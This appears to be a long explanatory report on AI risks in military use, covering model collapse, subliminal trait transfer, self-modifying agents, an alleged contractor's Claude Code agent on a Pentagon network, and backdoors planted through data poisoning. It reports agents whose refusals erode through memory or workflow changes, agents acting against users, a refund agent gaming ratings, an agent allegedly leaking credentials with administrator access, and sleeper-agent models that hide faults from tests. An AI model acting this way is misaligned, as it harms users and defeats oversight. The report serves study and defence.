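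Nothing shows that anyone trained a model on the ship report. But even a frozen model could have spread the error through retrieval. If another analyst had asked about the same ship, the software might have fetched the report and the model repeated its claim. A second report based on that answer would then have seemed to confirm the first. Intelligence officers call this problem circular reporting, and it long predates AI.

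Human review should break the loop, but people tend to review less carefully as they get used to a tool. Defense One (2026) describes Wharton business school research which found that people using language models spend less and less time checking the results. They rely on the model's judgement even when they know it is wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender".

### Checking only what the model flags

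Careful reviewers can also produce a misleading log if they look only at what the model shows them. Suppose a detector examines 1,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets. It flags 80 objects, 60 of which are real targets. Analysts check all 80, correctly confirming the 60 and rejecting the other 20. Nobody checks the remaining 920, and the software logs them all as negatives, including the 40 targets the detector missed.

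| | According to the log | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Number of targets | 60 | 100 |
| Targets the detector found | 60 | 60 |
| Share of targets found | 100% | 60% |
| Share of flagged objects that were targets | 75% | 75% |
| Share of all objects judged correctly | 98% | 94% |

The log contains every known target, and the detector found all of them, so its detection rate appears perfect. The only visible fault is the 20 false alarms.

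A contractor then retrains the detector on this log. If the new version learns the log exactly, it will flag the 60 confirmed targets and nothing else. It will score perfectly against the log, and the analysts will welcome the drop in false alarms. But it will still miss 40 of every 100 targets, and its training data now labels those 40 real targets as harmless.

The new version could also be worse than the old one. Suppose that 50 targets were in the open and 50 were under camouflage nets, and that the old detector found all of those in the open but only 10 of those under nets. In the log, those 10 are labelled as targets and the other 40 netted targets as harmless. If the new detector can't distinguish the 10 from the 40, it will learn that an object under a net has a 20% chance of being a target. If it flags only objects that are more likely than not to be targets, it will flag none of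 the netted ones. The true detection rate then falls from 60% to 50%, but the rate calculated from the next log, compiled in the same way, is again 100%.

Collecting more data doesn't help, because with 10,000 objects the log would contain 400 missed targets instead of 40. Analysts could instead check a random sample of what the detector passed over. A sample of 100 from the 920 would contain about four missed targets on average, with only about a 1% chance of containing none. But this would increase the analysts' work from 80 objects to 180. Logging unchecked objects as unknown and leaving them out of training would take less work. It would avoid teaching the detector that they are harmless, but wouldn't reveal how many targets it missed.

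All of these numbers are invented. There seem to be no public figures on how often military analysts check what a detector has ignored.

### Why copies of copies lose the rare cases

Even if analysts checked everything and fixed every mistake, a model trained on its own output could still get worse, because a sample never matches its source exactly. *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates this with a die. If you roll a fair die ten times, there is about a 16% chance that you never see a two, and about a 73% chance that at least one of the six numbers never appears. If you then make a new die that matches those ten rolls, it can't land on any missing number, and neither can any later die copied from it.

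Researchers call this kind of decline model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an early stage from a late one. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare cases (the tails of the distribution). In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety. *RAG Collapse* reports that a model's responses can also collapse when it retrieves documents it wrote itself, so collapse can happen even when the model's weights don't change.

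The mathematics is simplest for a bell curve. Take n samples from the curve, fit a new curve to them, take n samples from the new curve, and repeat. Maximum likelihood, a standard way to fit the curve, picks the one that makes the samples most probable. It slightly underestimates the variance, which is the average squared distance from the centre, because samples lie closer to their own average than to the true centre. On average each generation keeps a fraction 1 − 1/n of the variance:

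expected variance after k generations = (1 − 1/n)^k × original variance

With n = 100, about 37% of the variance remains after 100 generations, since 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37. The effect on rare events is much larger. An event at least three standard deviations from the centre starts with a probability of about 1 in 370. If the centre does not move and the variance falls to 37%, the probability of the same event drops to about 1 in 1.4 million.

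The average understates the typical loss of variance. A few runs keep a high variance and raise the average, while the median run ends with about 13% of the original variance. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n when estimating the variance removes the bias and keeps the average variance constant. But Shumailov and colleagues proved that even with this correction, the variance in any single run eventually shrinks to zero. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that the single run is what matters in practice, because a developer trains one sequence of models and can't practically average over many.

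Model collapse could take a very long time. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated that a bell curve loses its spread after roughly as many generations as there are samples in each generation, so a model with a million samples per generation would need about a million generations. They also studied a language model that learns only how often each word occurs. By their formula, a ship's name that appears three times in the original archive has about a 40% chance of surviving ten generations, while one that appears a hundred times is almost certain to survive.

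That is less reassuring for intelligence work than for most commercial uses, because a name that appears only three times may be the one an analyst needs.

### Does keeping the original data prevent collapse?

Shumailov and colleagues also tested OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next version on that dataset, and repeated the process. When they gave the first version a passage about medieval church towers, it continued with muddled remarks about architecture. Nine generations later, the model responded with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they instead kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, the model's performance declined only slightly.

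Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers usually add new data to the old data instead of throwing the old data away. They trained sequences of language models with 9 to 125 million weights on simple children's stories. When each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, the error on test stories rose. When the new stories joined the old ones, the error stayed level or fell. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "original" stories, so the starting point wasn't human text either.)

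They explained the difference with a simple statistical model. If synthetic data replaces the old data, each generation adds the same amount of error, so after k generations the error is k times as large as after the first. If the data accumulates, the new batch in generation i makes up only 1/i of the total, and the error it adds shrinks as 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.65. Generating more synthetic data each time without keeping the old data isn't enough, because the sum is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows slowly but without limit.

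Accumulation worked less well for a model that generated pictures of faces. The model's error still rose, though much more slowly than with replacement, and it seemed to stop generating details such as glasses.

Part of the dispute that followed was about what "collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, read 28 papers and found eight definitions. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because they counted any increase in error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same figure that collapse had been avoided, because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that companies can easily avoid several of the most dramatic scenarios, many of which assume that developers delete all their old data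 after each round. They still considered the loss of rare cases a real threat.

Other researchers are less reassured. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training data grows. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites an argument that accumulation only delays collapse. Xie and Hu wrote in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (August 2026) that mixing in synthetic data is safe only while its share stays below a limit that depends on the task. Researchers broadly agree that training a model only on its own output is harmful and that real data helps, but they still disagree about how much real data is enough and whether a limited loss of quality counts as collapse.

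Testers should also expect that collapse can make output more scattered instead of more uniform. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), the output of a diffusion model, a type common in image generation, became more scattered when the model had too little fresh data. A test that measured only variety could mistake this for an improvement.

The more optimistic results may not apply to a classified archive. Schaeffer and colleagues considered companies that train new models on ever larger collections of web data. If a contractor fine-tunes each new version only on the latest quarter's reports, the training is closer to the experiments in which new data replaced old, even if the older reports are still in storage.

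Data also goes out of date. Human reports from 2023 could help a model stay accurate about 2023, but keeping every image from Afghanistan would not have prepared Maven's detectors for Ukraine. The military needs a steady supply of new observations that people have made or checked without relying on the model, and these may become scarcer as analysts use the model more.

### Traits can pass through unrelated data

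Experiments on what researchers call subliminal learning suggest that removing every false statement from machine-written text may not be enough to make it safe to train on.

Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and Xie and Hu summarise their experiment. The researchers gave a base model a preference for owls, either by fine-tuning it or through its instructions. This model then generated data unrelated to owls. When they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on that data, the copy also came to prefer owls. Filtering the data to keep only properly formatted examples did not prevent this. The effect also appeared with computer code and with written-out reasoning, and the same process could pass on a harmful trait.

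It did not appear when the teacher and the student came from different base models. A short calculation helps to explain why. Let w be the base model's weights and w + δ the teacher's, where δ is a small change. For any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by approximately Jδ, where J describes how the output responds to a small change in each weight. One training step towards the teacher's output changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the step size. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, multiply the change by δ:

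δᵀ(ηJᵀJδ) = η|Jδ|² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, so to a first approximation, imitating the teacher never moves the student in the opposite direction, whatever the data is about. The calculation doesn't apply if the student and teacher have different base models, because their starting weights differ.

Many models on classified networks are likely to share a base model, because many users will have copies of the same few commercial models. One command might fine-tune its copy on poor data, making it less honest, and then use it to write thousands of maintenance summaries. If another command fine-tuned its copy of the same model on those summaries, that copy might become less honest too, even if reviewers had found every summary accurate.

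Nobody has shown this happening with military data. In the owl experiment, the student trained directly on one teacher's output, but an archive mixes text from several models with human writing and corrections, which could weaken the effect. Xie and Hu also say it is an open question whether traits persist through several rounds of training.

The Pentagon's move away from Claude may provide some accidental protection. ChatGPT and Grok have different base models, so they would be unlikely to pick up Claude's hidden traits if trained on reports that Claude helped write. They could still learn any false claims in those reports, because the claims are in the text.

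## Can an AI system change itself without anyone deciding it should?

When a model's answers reach its training data through an archive, a person still starts each training run. Engineers have also built systems that change without a person starting each update. Some save notes that alter their later answers, some write new tools for themselves, and a few produce training data that a program automatically uses to update their weights.

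An AI system can change in ways that nobody chose, but only if somebody has first given it write access. A language model only produces text. The software around it reads that text and carries out any valid command it finds. If the model writes "save this note" and the software has no command for saving notes, no note is saved. A frozen model without write access to any part of the deployed configuration therefore can't modify itself, however capable it is.

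No public report describes self-modification on a classified network, and one account suggests there was little opportunity for it. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn described Claude on classified systems as more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. She said it sat on top of existing software, appeared only in tightly controlled places and had no connection to "effectors", a military term for weapons and other equipment that acts on the world. She was describing one model, which the department says it has since stopped using, and Army Cyber Command's agents may work quite differently. The evidence about what self-modification does to a system comes from civilian laboratories.

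### The permission each route needs

| Route | Permission the system needs | What changes | How staff can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing to long-term memory | Write access to the store of saved notes | The text the model receives in later sessions | Delete the notes |
| Editing instructions or tools | Write access to the files that hold the system prompt or the tools | The model's standing instructions, or what its commands do | Restore the earlier files |
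| Changing the code that runs the agent | Write access to that program, and a restart that loads the new version | Potentially every step between question and answer, including filters | Reinstall the earlier program |
| Producing data for an automatic weight update | Write access to a place where a training program collects data; the program must also install its results without a person's approval | The weights or an adapter | Reinstall the earlier weights, if someone kept them |

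These permissions overlap in practice. A coding agent's notes, instructions, tools and program are usually all files, so an operator who lets the agent edit everything in its own folder may allow far more than they meant to. Weights are harder to reach because the model normally has no access to them. It only supplies data, and a separate training program updates the weights.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe all such changes with one formula:

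θ_next = f(θ, τ, r)

Here θ is the agent's current model, memory, tools and workflow (the order in which it does things), τ is the record of what it did on a task, and r is the feedback it received. Engineers design the update rule f to raise the agent's scores. If r measures only whether the code works, the rule doesn't protect the agent's refusals, its care with private data, or anything else that r leaves out. The researchers call the unintended harm that can follow "misevolution", and they looked for it in several existing self-improving systems.

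### Notes that weaken refusals

Memory needs the least access of any route, and the damage can still be large. Shao and colleagues tested SE-Agent, a coding agent that attempts software repairs, summarises the strategies that worked and reads those summaries before later attempts. They ran it for three rounds with Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B as the model, then asked it to write harmful programs. Without the notes it had refused 99.4% of these requests. With them, it refused 54.4%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. (The other 25% were neither refusals nor successes.)

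The model's weights were identical in both tests. SE-Agent was designed to produce better software repairs, and the loss of refusals was a side effect that required no attacker.

The researchers also simulated a customer service agent for 100 rounds, checking it every ten rounds with ten test questions. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, then suddenly got much worse. The logs showed that it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. From then on it treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings. The test was small, but it suggests that a single episode can change an agent's behaviour.

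In a larger experiment, the researchers wrote 40 misleading work histories by hand and gave them to seven models. On average, the models acted against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8% of cases. Without the histories, none did. The researchers chose histories likely to cause this behaviour, so the result shows how readily models follow a misleading history, not how often such histories would form in ordinary use.

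An agent that drafts intelligence summaries could easily change its own behaviour without anyone deciding it should. Suppose it saves a note whenever an officer approves a draft without changes, and officers approve drafts faster when they contain fewer caveats. The notes will then steer the agent towards leaving caveats out. Something similar happened to ChatGPT when OpenAI trained it on users' approval, but here nobody has trained the model, and checking its weights would not reveal the change.

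Shao and colleagues tried telling SE-Agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently. Its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Deleting the memories would presumably have restored the original rate, but the agent would also have lost whatever it had learned about repairing software.

### Tools that outlive their first task

An agent that writes its own tools can save a lot of time, but it may later use a tool for an unsuitable job. In one of Shao and colleagues' examples, an agent wrote a tool to remove personal details from customer records, using a fixed list that included names and phone numbers. It later used the tool on medical records, and the tool left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients. Similarly, an agent on a military network might write a tool to strip names from maintenance logs and later use it on patrol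 reports, leaving in the unit numbers and grid references.

To measure the problem, the researchers built 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as unpacking an archive of files, and gave the agent a reason to write a tool. The second was similar but carried a security risk, such as unpacking an archive built to overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. Across eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. Some of the tools were flawed from the start, and others were sound but the agent skipped a check when using them.

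The individual scores ranged from 56% to 76%, a difference of only five cases out of 25, so they are a poor guide to which model is safest. The high average is more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the eight models tested, was also the judge.

Agents can also adopt tools that other people have written. Researchers hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, making 371 samples, and tested whether agents would refuse to turn them into tools. The best model refused 7.28% of the samples, and GPT-4o refused only one (0.27%). When the researchers told the best model to assess each project's safety first, it refused 69%. It still accepted about three in ten malicious projects, so somebody else needs to check what such an agent installs.

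An agent on a classified network could not fetch such projects directly, because the network is separated from the internet. It could still adopt tools from the network's own software library, so its safety would depend on how carefully people checked what went into that library.

Some agents make these changes in the middle of a job. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent as the first software agent to keep improving itself while it runs, mainly by changing its own tools. Such an agent might be using different tools within hours of an inspector approving it.

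### An agent that rewrites its own program

The idea of a self-improving program is much older than language models. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, proposed the Gödel machine, which would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice for a complicated system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

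The system starts with one simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round, it picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. It uses the chosen agent's test logs to propose an improvement, which the agent then writes into its own code. The researchers' program tests the new version on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. The language model that writes the changes, an updated release of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, does not change during the process.

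Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test of repairs to existing software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages. The improvements were ones a human programmer might make. One version could replace a single line where the original had to rewrite the whole file, and another made several attempts at a task and picked the best. These scores are old, and SWE-bench tasks were probably in the models' training data, but both the first and last agents had that advantage.

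The changes also kept working when the researchers swapped the model. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the self-modified one solved 59.5%. So on a classified system, replacing the supplier's model wouldn't necessarily remove the changes an agent had made to the code around it.

Self-modification was the purpose of this experiment, and Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful behaviour in the resulting agents. But they warned that changes chosen only for their test scores could introduce faults that the tests don't measure.

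Shao and colleagues found a fault of this kind in a different system, AFlow, which searches for better workflows. After 20 rounds of improving its performance on programming tasks, it refused 5.6% of requests for harmful code, down from 36.3%. The share of successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The new workflow looked harmless. The model wrote three answers and then chose among them, but the selection step favoured detailed answers, and refusals contain little detail.

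If each attempt has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal and the system refuses only when all three attempts are refusals, the chance of a refusal is roughly 0.363³, or about 4.8%. That is close to the measured 5.6%, although three attempts by one model at the same request aren't really independent. The Darwin Gödel Machine also discovered how to make several attempts and pick one, so a higher coding score could come with fewer refusals there too.

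Zhang and colleagues did not let the agents modify the program that maintained the archive and chose which agent to modify next. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the newer Hyperagents and the earlier Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. Reviewers of such a system would have to check how it makes changes as well as the changes themselves.

### A model that writes its own lessons

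*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which a model writes its own training data. The model reads a passage and lists statements that follow from it. A training program fine-tunes an adapter on those statements, then tests the updated model on questions about the passage without showing it the text. Lists that lead to better answers become examples for training the model to write better lists.

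The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and passages from SQuAD, a standard reading test. The table shows the share of questions the model answered correctly after learning one passage at a time.

| What the model trained on | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and the model's own statements, before it had practised writing them | 39.7% |
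| The passage and statements by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% |
| The passage and the model's own statements, after two rounds of practice | 47.0% |

The method has an obvious appeal for an intelligence agency, because training the model directly on a report taught it almost nothing. It also needs little equipment at this scale, with one round of practice taking about six hours on two high-end processors. The US Air Force and Army helped to fund the research, though this doesn't show that either uses the method.

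The weight changes in SEAL were intended, but forgetting was a side effect. When the researchers updated the model on one passage after another, its answers about earlier passages gradually got worse. The model never collapsed completely, although they had not built in any protection against forgetting.

A bigger obstacle to using SEAL on operational data is that intelligence reports don't come with questions and correct answers, as every passage in the experiment did. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions, which would let the process run on any archive. But if a report wrongly claimed that a ship was carrying nuclear components, the model could write a question about those components and count the false answer as correct. The process would then reward the model for learning the mistake.

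*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up to SEAL, defines a self-edit broadly enough to include changes to a model's weights, its behaviour in use or the code around it. In the experiments, however, the model could choose only training data and settings, as in SEAL, and a fixed program applied the update. The broader kind of self-edit remains mostly an idea in this line of research, although the Darwin Gödel Machine does edit the code around its model.

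Self-training can also weaken refusals. Shao and colleagues tested models trained with Absolute Zero, a method in which a model invents programming problems and learns by solving them. Safety scores fell for every model, even though the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. Fine-tuning on harmless human data can also weaken refusals, but a contractor has the chance to add some refusals to that data, whereas in Absolute Zero the model produces the data during training.

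This decline was gradual over 200 training steps, unlike the sudden change in the refund agent. Regular tests might therefore catch a drift in the weights before it became serious, but miss a bad memory that formed the day after a test. Extra safety training raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

### Limiting what an agent can reach

All of these side effects depended on write access, so an operator can prevent them by withholding it. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran its agents in a sandbox, an isolated space from which they couldn't alter the host computer. It also limited their running time and network access, and kept a record of every version. An agent in daily use needs more access to be useful, but ordinary computer security has ways to limit the damage.

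The agent should have its own account. If it uses an employee's login, the network identifies it as the employee, and staff can't easily tell afterwards whether the agent or the employee deleted a file. They also can't block the agent without blocking the employee. A separate account solves both problems and lets the operator give the agent fewer rights than the person it works for.

Under the rule of least privilege, an account should have only the rights its task requires. An agent that fixes a mapping program needs to read that program's code and propose changes. It doesn't need to create servers, read personnel files or approve its own proposals. Rights can also be riskier in combination. It may be reasonable to let one agent read sensitive files and another contact outside websites, but an agent that can do both can leak the files by mistake.

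Credentials, the passwords or digital keys that prove an account's identity, should also expire quickly. Someone who steals a 60-day password could have up to 1,440 hours to use it, compared with at most one hour for a one-hour key. Quick expiry won't help much if the agent leaks each new key as it receives it, so it works best alongside limits on where the agent can send data.

The agent should not be able to change its own configuration. Its instructions, tools and program can sit in files that it can read but not change, and a person or a separate system can install new versions. Giving the agent administrator access undermines this protection, because an administrator can usually change who may write to a file. An agent that files its reports in the archive it searches also changes its own future inputs, even if every configuration file is locked.

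Memory is the hardest case, since an agent that can't save anything will repeat its mistakes. An operator could have a person approve each note before the agent saves it, but someone who has approved a hundred harmless notes may not read the next one carefully. Clearing the memory after each assignment is cruder but probably more reliable.

At the scale of military use, this is a substantial administrative job. Wayne Williams reports in *Pentagon workers increasingly rely on autonomous AI agents* that Pentagon staff were running about 25,000 agent sessions a day on unclassified networks. If somebody spent five minutes checking the permissions of each of the department's 100,000 agents four times a year, the work would take about 33,000 hours a year, or roughly 17 full-time staff. An organisation of 3 million people could provide that many staff, but they could only check the agents it knows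 exist.

### The contractor's agent on NIPRNet

On 29 October 2026, WIRED reported that a contractor for the consulting firm Accenture had connected a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to a Pentagon system. The agent allegedly ran there for two months. WIRED relied on unnamed sources, and Constantin (2026), who summarised the report in *Accenture contractor’s Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network*, could not verify it independently.

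Several intelligence agencies used the system, which was on NIPRNet, the department's unclassified network. The system held controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but is sensitive enough to need review before release. According to WIRED's sources, the contractor gave the agent their own login so it could write code and set up cloud servers. The login gave the agent administrator access and let it bypass the normal login controls.

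The agent also needed an internet connection. It appears to have sent the contractor's login details, other passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets US technical standards, had flagged the site as high-risk. A flaw in the site could let hackers give instructions to a coding agent and steal credentials. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* reports that there is no public evidence that anyone exploited the flaw. TechRadar's *'It’s 100 percent a national security threat'* describes the leak of the login details as confirmed, but the other accounts of the same WIRED story are more cautious.

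Accenture said the allegations "were thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit". It did not name the investigators or say whether it denied that the agent had been connected at all. The department declined to discuss its networks. Without a published investigation, outsiders can't determine whether the allegations are true.

Nothing in these reports suggests that the agent modified itself. If they are accurate, the case shows how an agent can get far more access than its task requires without the network's owner deciding to grant it. With its own limited-rights account, the agent could have written code without controlling the servers. Short-lived keys would have made any stolen login less useful, and a block on unapproved websites might have stopped the transfer.

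The same thing would be harder on SIPRNet or JWICS, because Claude Code normally relies on a model running on computers outside the user's network, and neither SIPRNet nor JWICS is connected to the internet. WIRED found no indication that hackers had entered a classified system.

Code can still cross the gap when people carry it over. The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says* notes that developers often test tools on NIPRNet before moving them to classified networks. Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency hacker, told WIRED that code could behave normally on the unclassified network and then do something malicious on a secret one. He was describing a risk, and it is not publicly known whether any code the agent wrote has moved to a classified network.

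## Could someone plant a fault through the data or the weights?

A model's weights can hide a fault that does no harm on one network but causes damage on another, much as malicious code can. Weights are harder to inspect than code because nobody can read billions of numbers as they would a program. Researchers have planted such faults in hundreds of models by tampering with their training data. No public report describes anyone doing this to a model on a classified network, but both the attacker and the victim would have little reason to disclose it.

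### How a hidden trigger works

Some data poisoning makes a model worse all the time, and ordinary tests will probably reveal that. A backdoor is harder to find because the fault appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. Suppose a model summarises shipping reports accurately, except that it leaves out anything suspicious when a certain company owns the ship. If none of the testers' 10,000 reports mention that company, the model can get a perfect score.

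Microsoft (2026) distinguishes a backdoor in a model's weights from tampering with the code that runs the model. An attacker can hide malware in a model's files that runs when someone loads the model, and ordinary malware scanners are the first defence against this. Those scanners can't detect a backdoor in the weights, because it contains no malicious code. The model has learned an exception from its training examples, much as it might learn that an abbreviation means something different in the Navy.

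The trigger can be a word, a topic or a date. It can also be several fragments scattered through a conversation, or the act of fine-tuning the model, according to *You Are the Trigger* (2026). A fine-tuning trigger would be a serious problem for the Pentagon's plan to train copies of commercial models, because a model could pass every test on arrival and develop its fault only after the Pentagon trained it on harmless data.

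### Ways into a classified network

An enemy doesn't need access to a classified network to put material on it, because intelligence agencies collect the enemy's documents, photograph its vehicles and record its radio traffic. Armies have long used decoys, forged papers and staged signals to fool analysts, and the same material could end up in a training set. For example, an enemy could paint a marking on ordinary lorries for a year, so that analysts correctly label every vehicle with that marking as harmless. A detector trained on those labels might then ignore a missile launcher with the same marking.

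This attack would be slow and uncertain. The enemy can't tell whether the photographs reached the training set or whether the detector learned from them what the enemy intended. The enemy also usually controls only the input, while an analyst chooses the label or writes the assessment.

Insiders who label or select the data can control the model's input and the answer it is trained to give, and may see how it performs afterwards. Maven's early labels were so inconsistent that a few deliberate errors would hardly have stood out.

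Third, an attacker could plant a fault in the weights, adapters and code that the department has to import to run commercial AI. A digital signature can show that nobody altered a file after the supplier signed it, but a supplier can unknowingly sign a poisoned model.

### Why 250 documents can be enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reported that a large training set didn't dilute a small amount of poisoned data. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

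They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. The planted fault was deliberately harmless and made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase but write normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight models, those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

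One likely reason is that clean documents hardly ever contain the trigger, so training on more of them does little to correct what the model learned about it. Larger models also need fewer examples to learn something.

The figure of 250 applies to one simple fault, and Anthropic says the experiments covered "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". A subtler fault, such as misjudging one kind of ship, may need more examples. The largest model tested was also much smaller than today's leading commercial models. The researchers did not show that a fault planted at this stage would survive the safety training companies carry out before release.

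### Fewer examples for fine-tuning

The Pentagon's plan would start from a finished model, so the study's fine-tuning experiments are more relevant. In one, Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they included a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. A version trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, refused every harmful request without the trigger and complied with 96% of those with it.

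They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole set contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. They summarised the results with a formula:

success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^b)

Here n is the total number of examples and b is the number of poisoned ones. The fit is too rough to predict exact numbers, but it shows that diluting poisoned examples with clean ones gives little protection. When n rises from 1,000 to 100,000, the attacker needs only about five more poisoned examples for the same success rate.

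Checking a sample of the data by hand would therefore be a weak defence. If 60 of 100,000 examples are poisoned and an inspector reads 1,000 at random, the chance that the sample contains any poisoned examples is only about 45%, and the inspector would still have to recognise them.

These results apply more directly to insiders than to an enemy with forged documents, because each poisoned example paired a request with an answer the attacker chose. Companies often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate, although Souly and colleagues note that researchers have done less work on how practical this is. If the department trained a model on raw intercepted documents, the 250-document experiment would be the closer comparison, because the documents in that experiment contained whatever the attacker wrote.

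Further clean training can weaken a planted fault. When the researchers trained a model on all the poisoned examples first and then on about 100,000 clean ones, the trigger almost stopped working. In another test, about 100 examples of German questions answered in English cut the German-switching fault's success rate to below 30%. But the researchers already knew which fault those examples had to correct. A military team that suspected a fault without knowing what it was would not know which corrections to write.

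### Removing a fault without knowing the trigger

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave well in testing but badly when a trigger appeared. One trigger was the current year in the system prompt, according to *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026). The faults survived fine-tuning on good behaviour, reinforcement learning from human ratings, and adversarial training, in which testers search for bad behaviour and train the model to stop it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so the model looked safer but kept the fault.

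Souly and colleagues easily removed some of the faults they planted, which seems to conflict with that result, but their models were different. Hubinger's team had full control of the training and found that faults lasted best in larger models and in those trained to reason privately before answering. They also found that the most effective remedy was fine-tuning on correct examples, as Souly and colleagues did, especially on smaller models.

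More specialised methods have since done better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that targeted latent adversarial training removed planted faults more effectively, even when the defender did not know the trigger. This method disturbs the model's internal activity to provoke a type of bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well anyway. The defender still needs some idea of which behaviour to provoke.

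A cruder approach is to delete parts of the model to try to remove the fault. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) found in *ToxScreen* that this partly worked for faults that switched off refusals. Removing half of certain components cut the fault's success rate from about 21% to 10% or 7%, depending on the components, but also lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by about a quarter. For a fault that made answers hostile in tone, removing 90% of a model could make the fault appear more often, even as the model's general ability fell to the level of guessing.

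### Can a scanner find the trigger?

In February 2026, Microsoft released research on a scanner that searches a model for likely triggers. It relies on three clues: poisoned models tend to reproduce fragments of the data used to poison them, they show unusual attention patterns when the trigger appears, and part of a trigger is often enough to set off the fault. The scanner needs the model's weights, so it could be used by anyone who holds the files of an open model, but not by a customer with only remote access to a proprietary one.

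*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models poisoned with faults that always produce the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13. The models had at most 14 billion weights, and the scanner did less well when the fault was insecure code, which can take many forms. A capable enemy could also run a public scanner on its own poisoned models and use one that passed.

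Hughes and colleagues tried a harder and more realistic problem in July 2026. They made about 800 poisoned models, each with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. They assumed the defender has the weights and knows what kind of behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean model for comparison. Their best method added each of about 24,000 word fragments to roughly 150 prompts and ranked the fragments by how often the bad behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases.

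Their list included the real trigger, however, and an inspector could not be sure that theirs would. Testing 24,000 single fragments on 150 prompts requires 3.6 million answers. Testing every pair requires about 86 billion, and triggers can be longer than two fragments. Microsoft's third clue would help here, because part of a long trigger may be enough to activate the fault.

Many of the other high-ranking fragments were false leads. On one poisoned model meant to label messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of randomly chosen fragments made it label harmful messages as safe, so the trigger's top ranking was meaningless. A second test, which measured how strongly each fragment interfered with the model's refusal mechanism, removed most false leads. Hughes and colleagues concluded that no method reliably finds every backdoor, although a model that almost any fragment can disrupt is itself suspicious.

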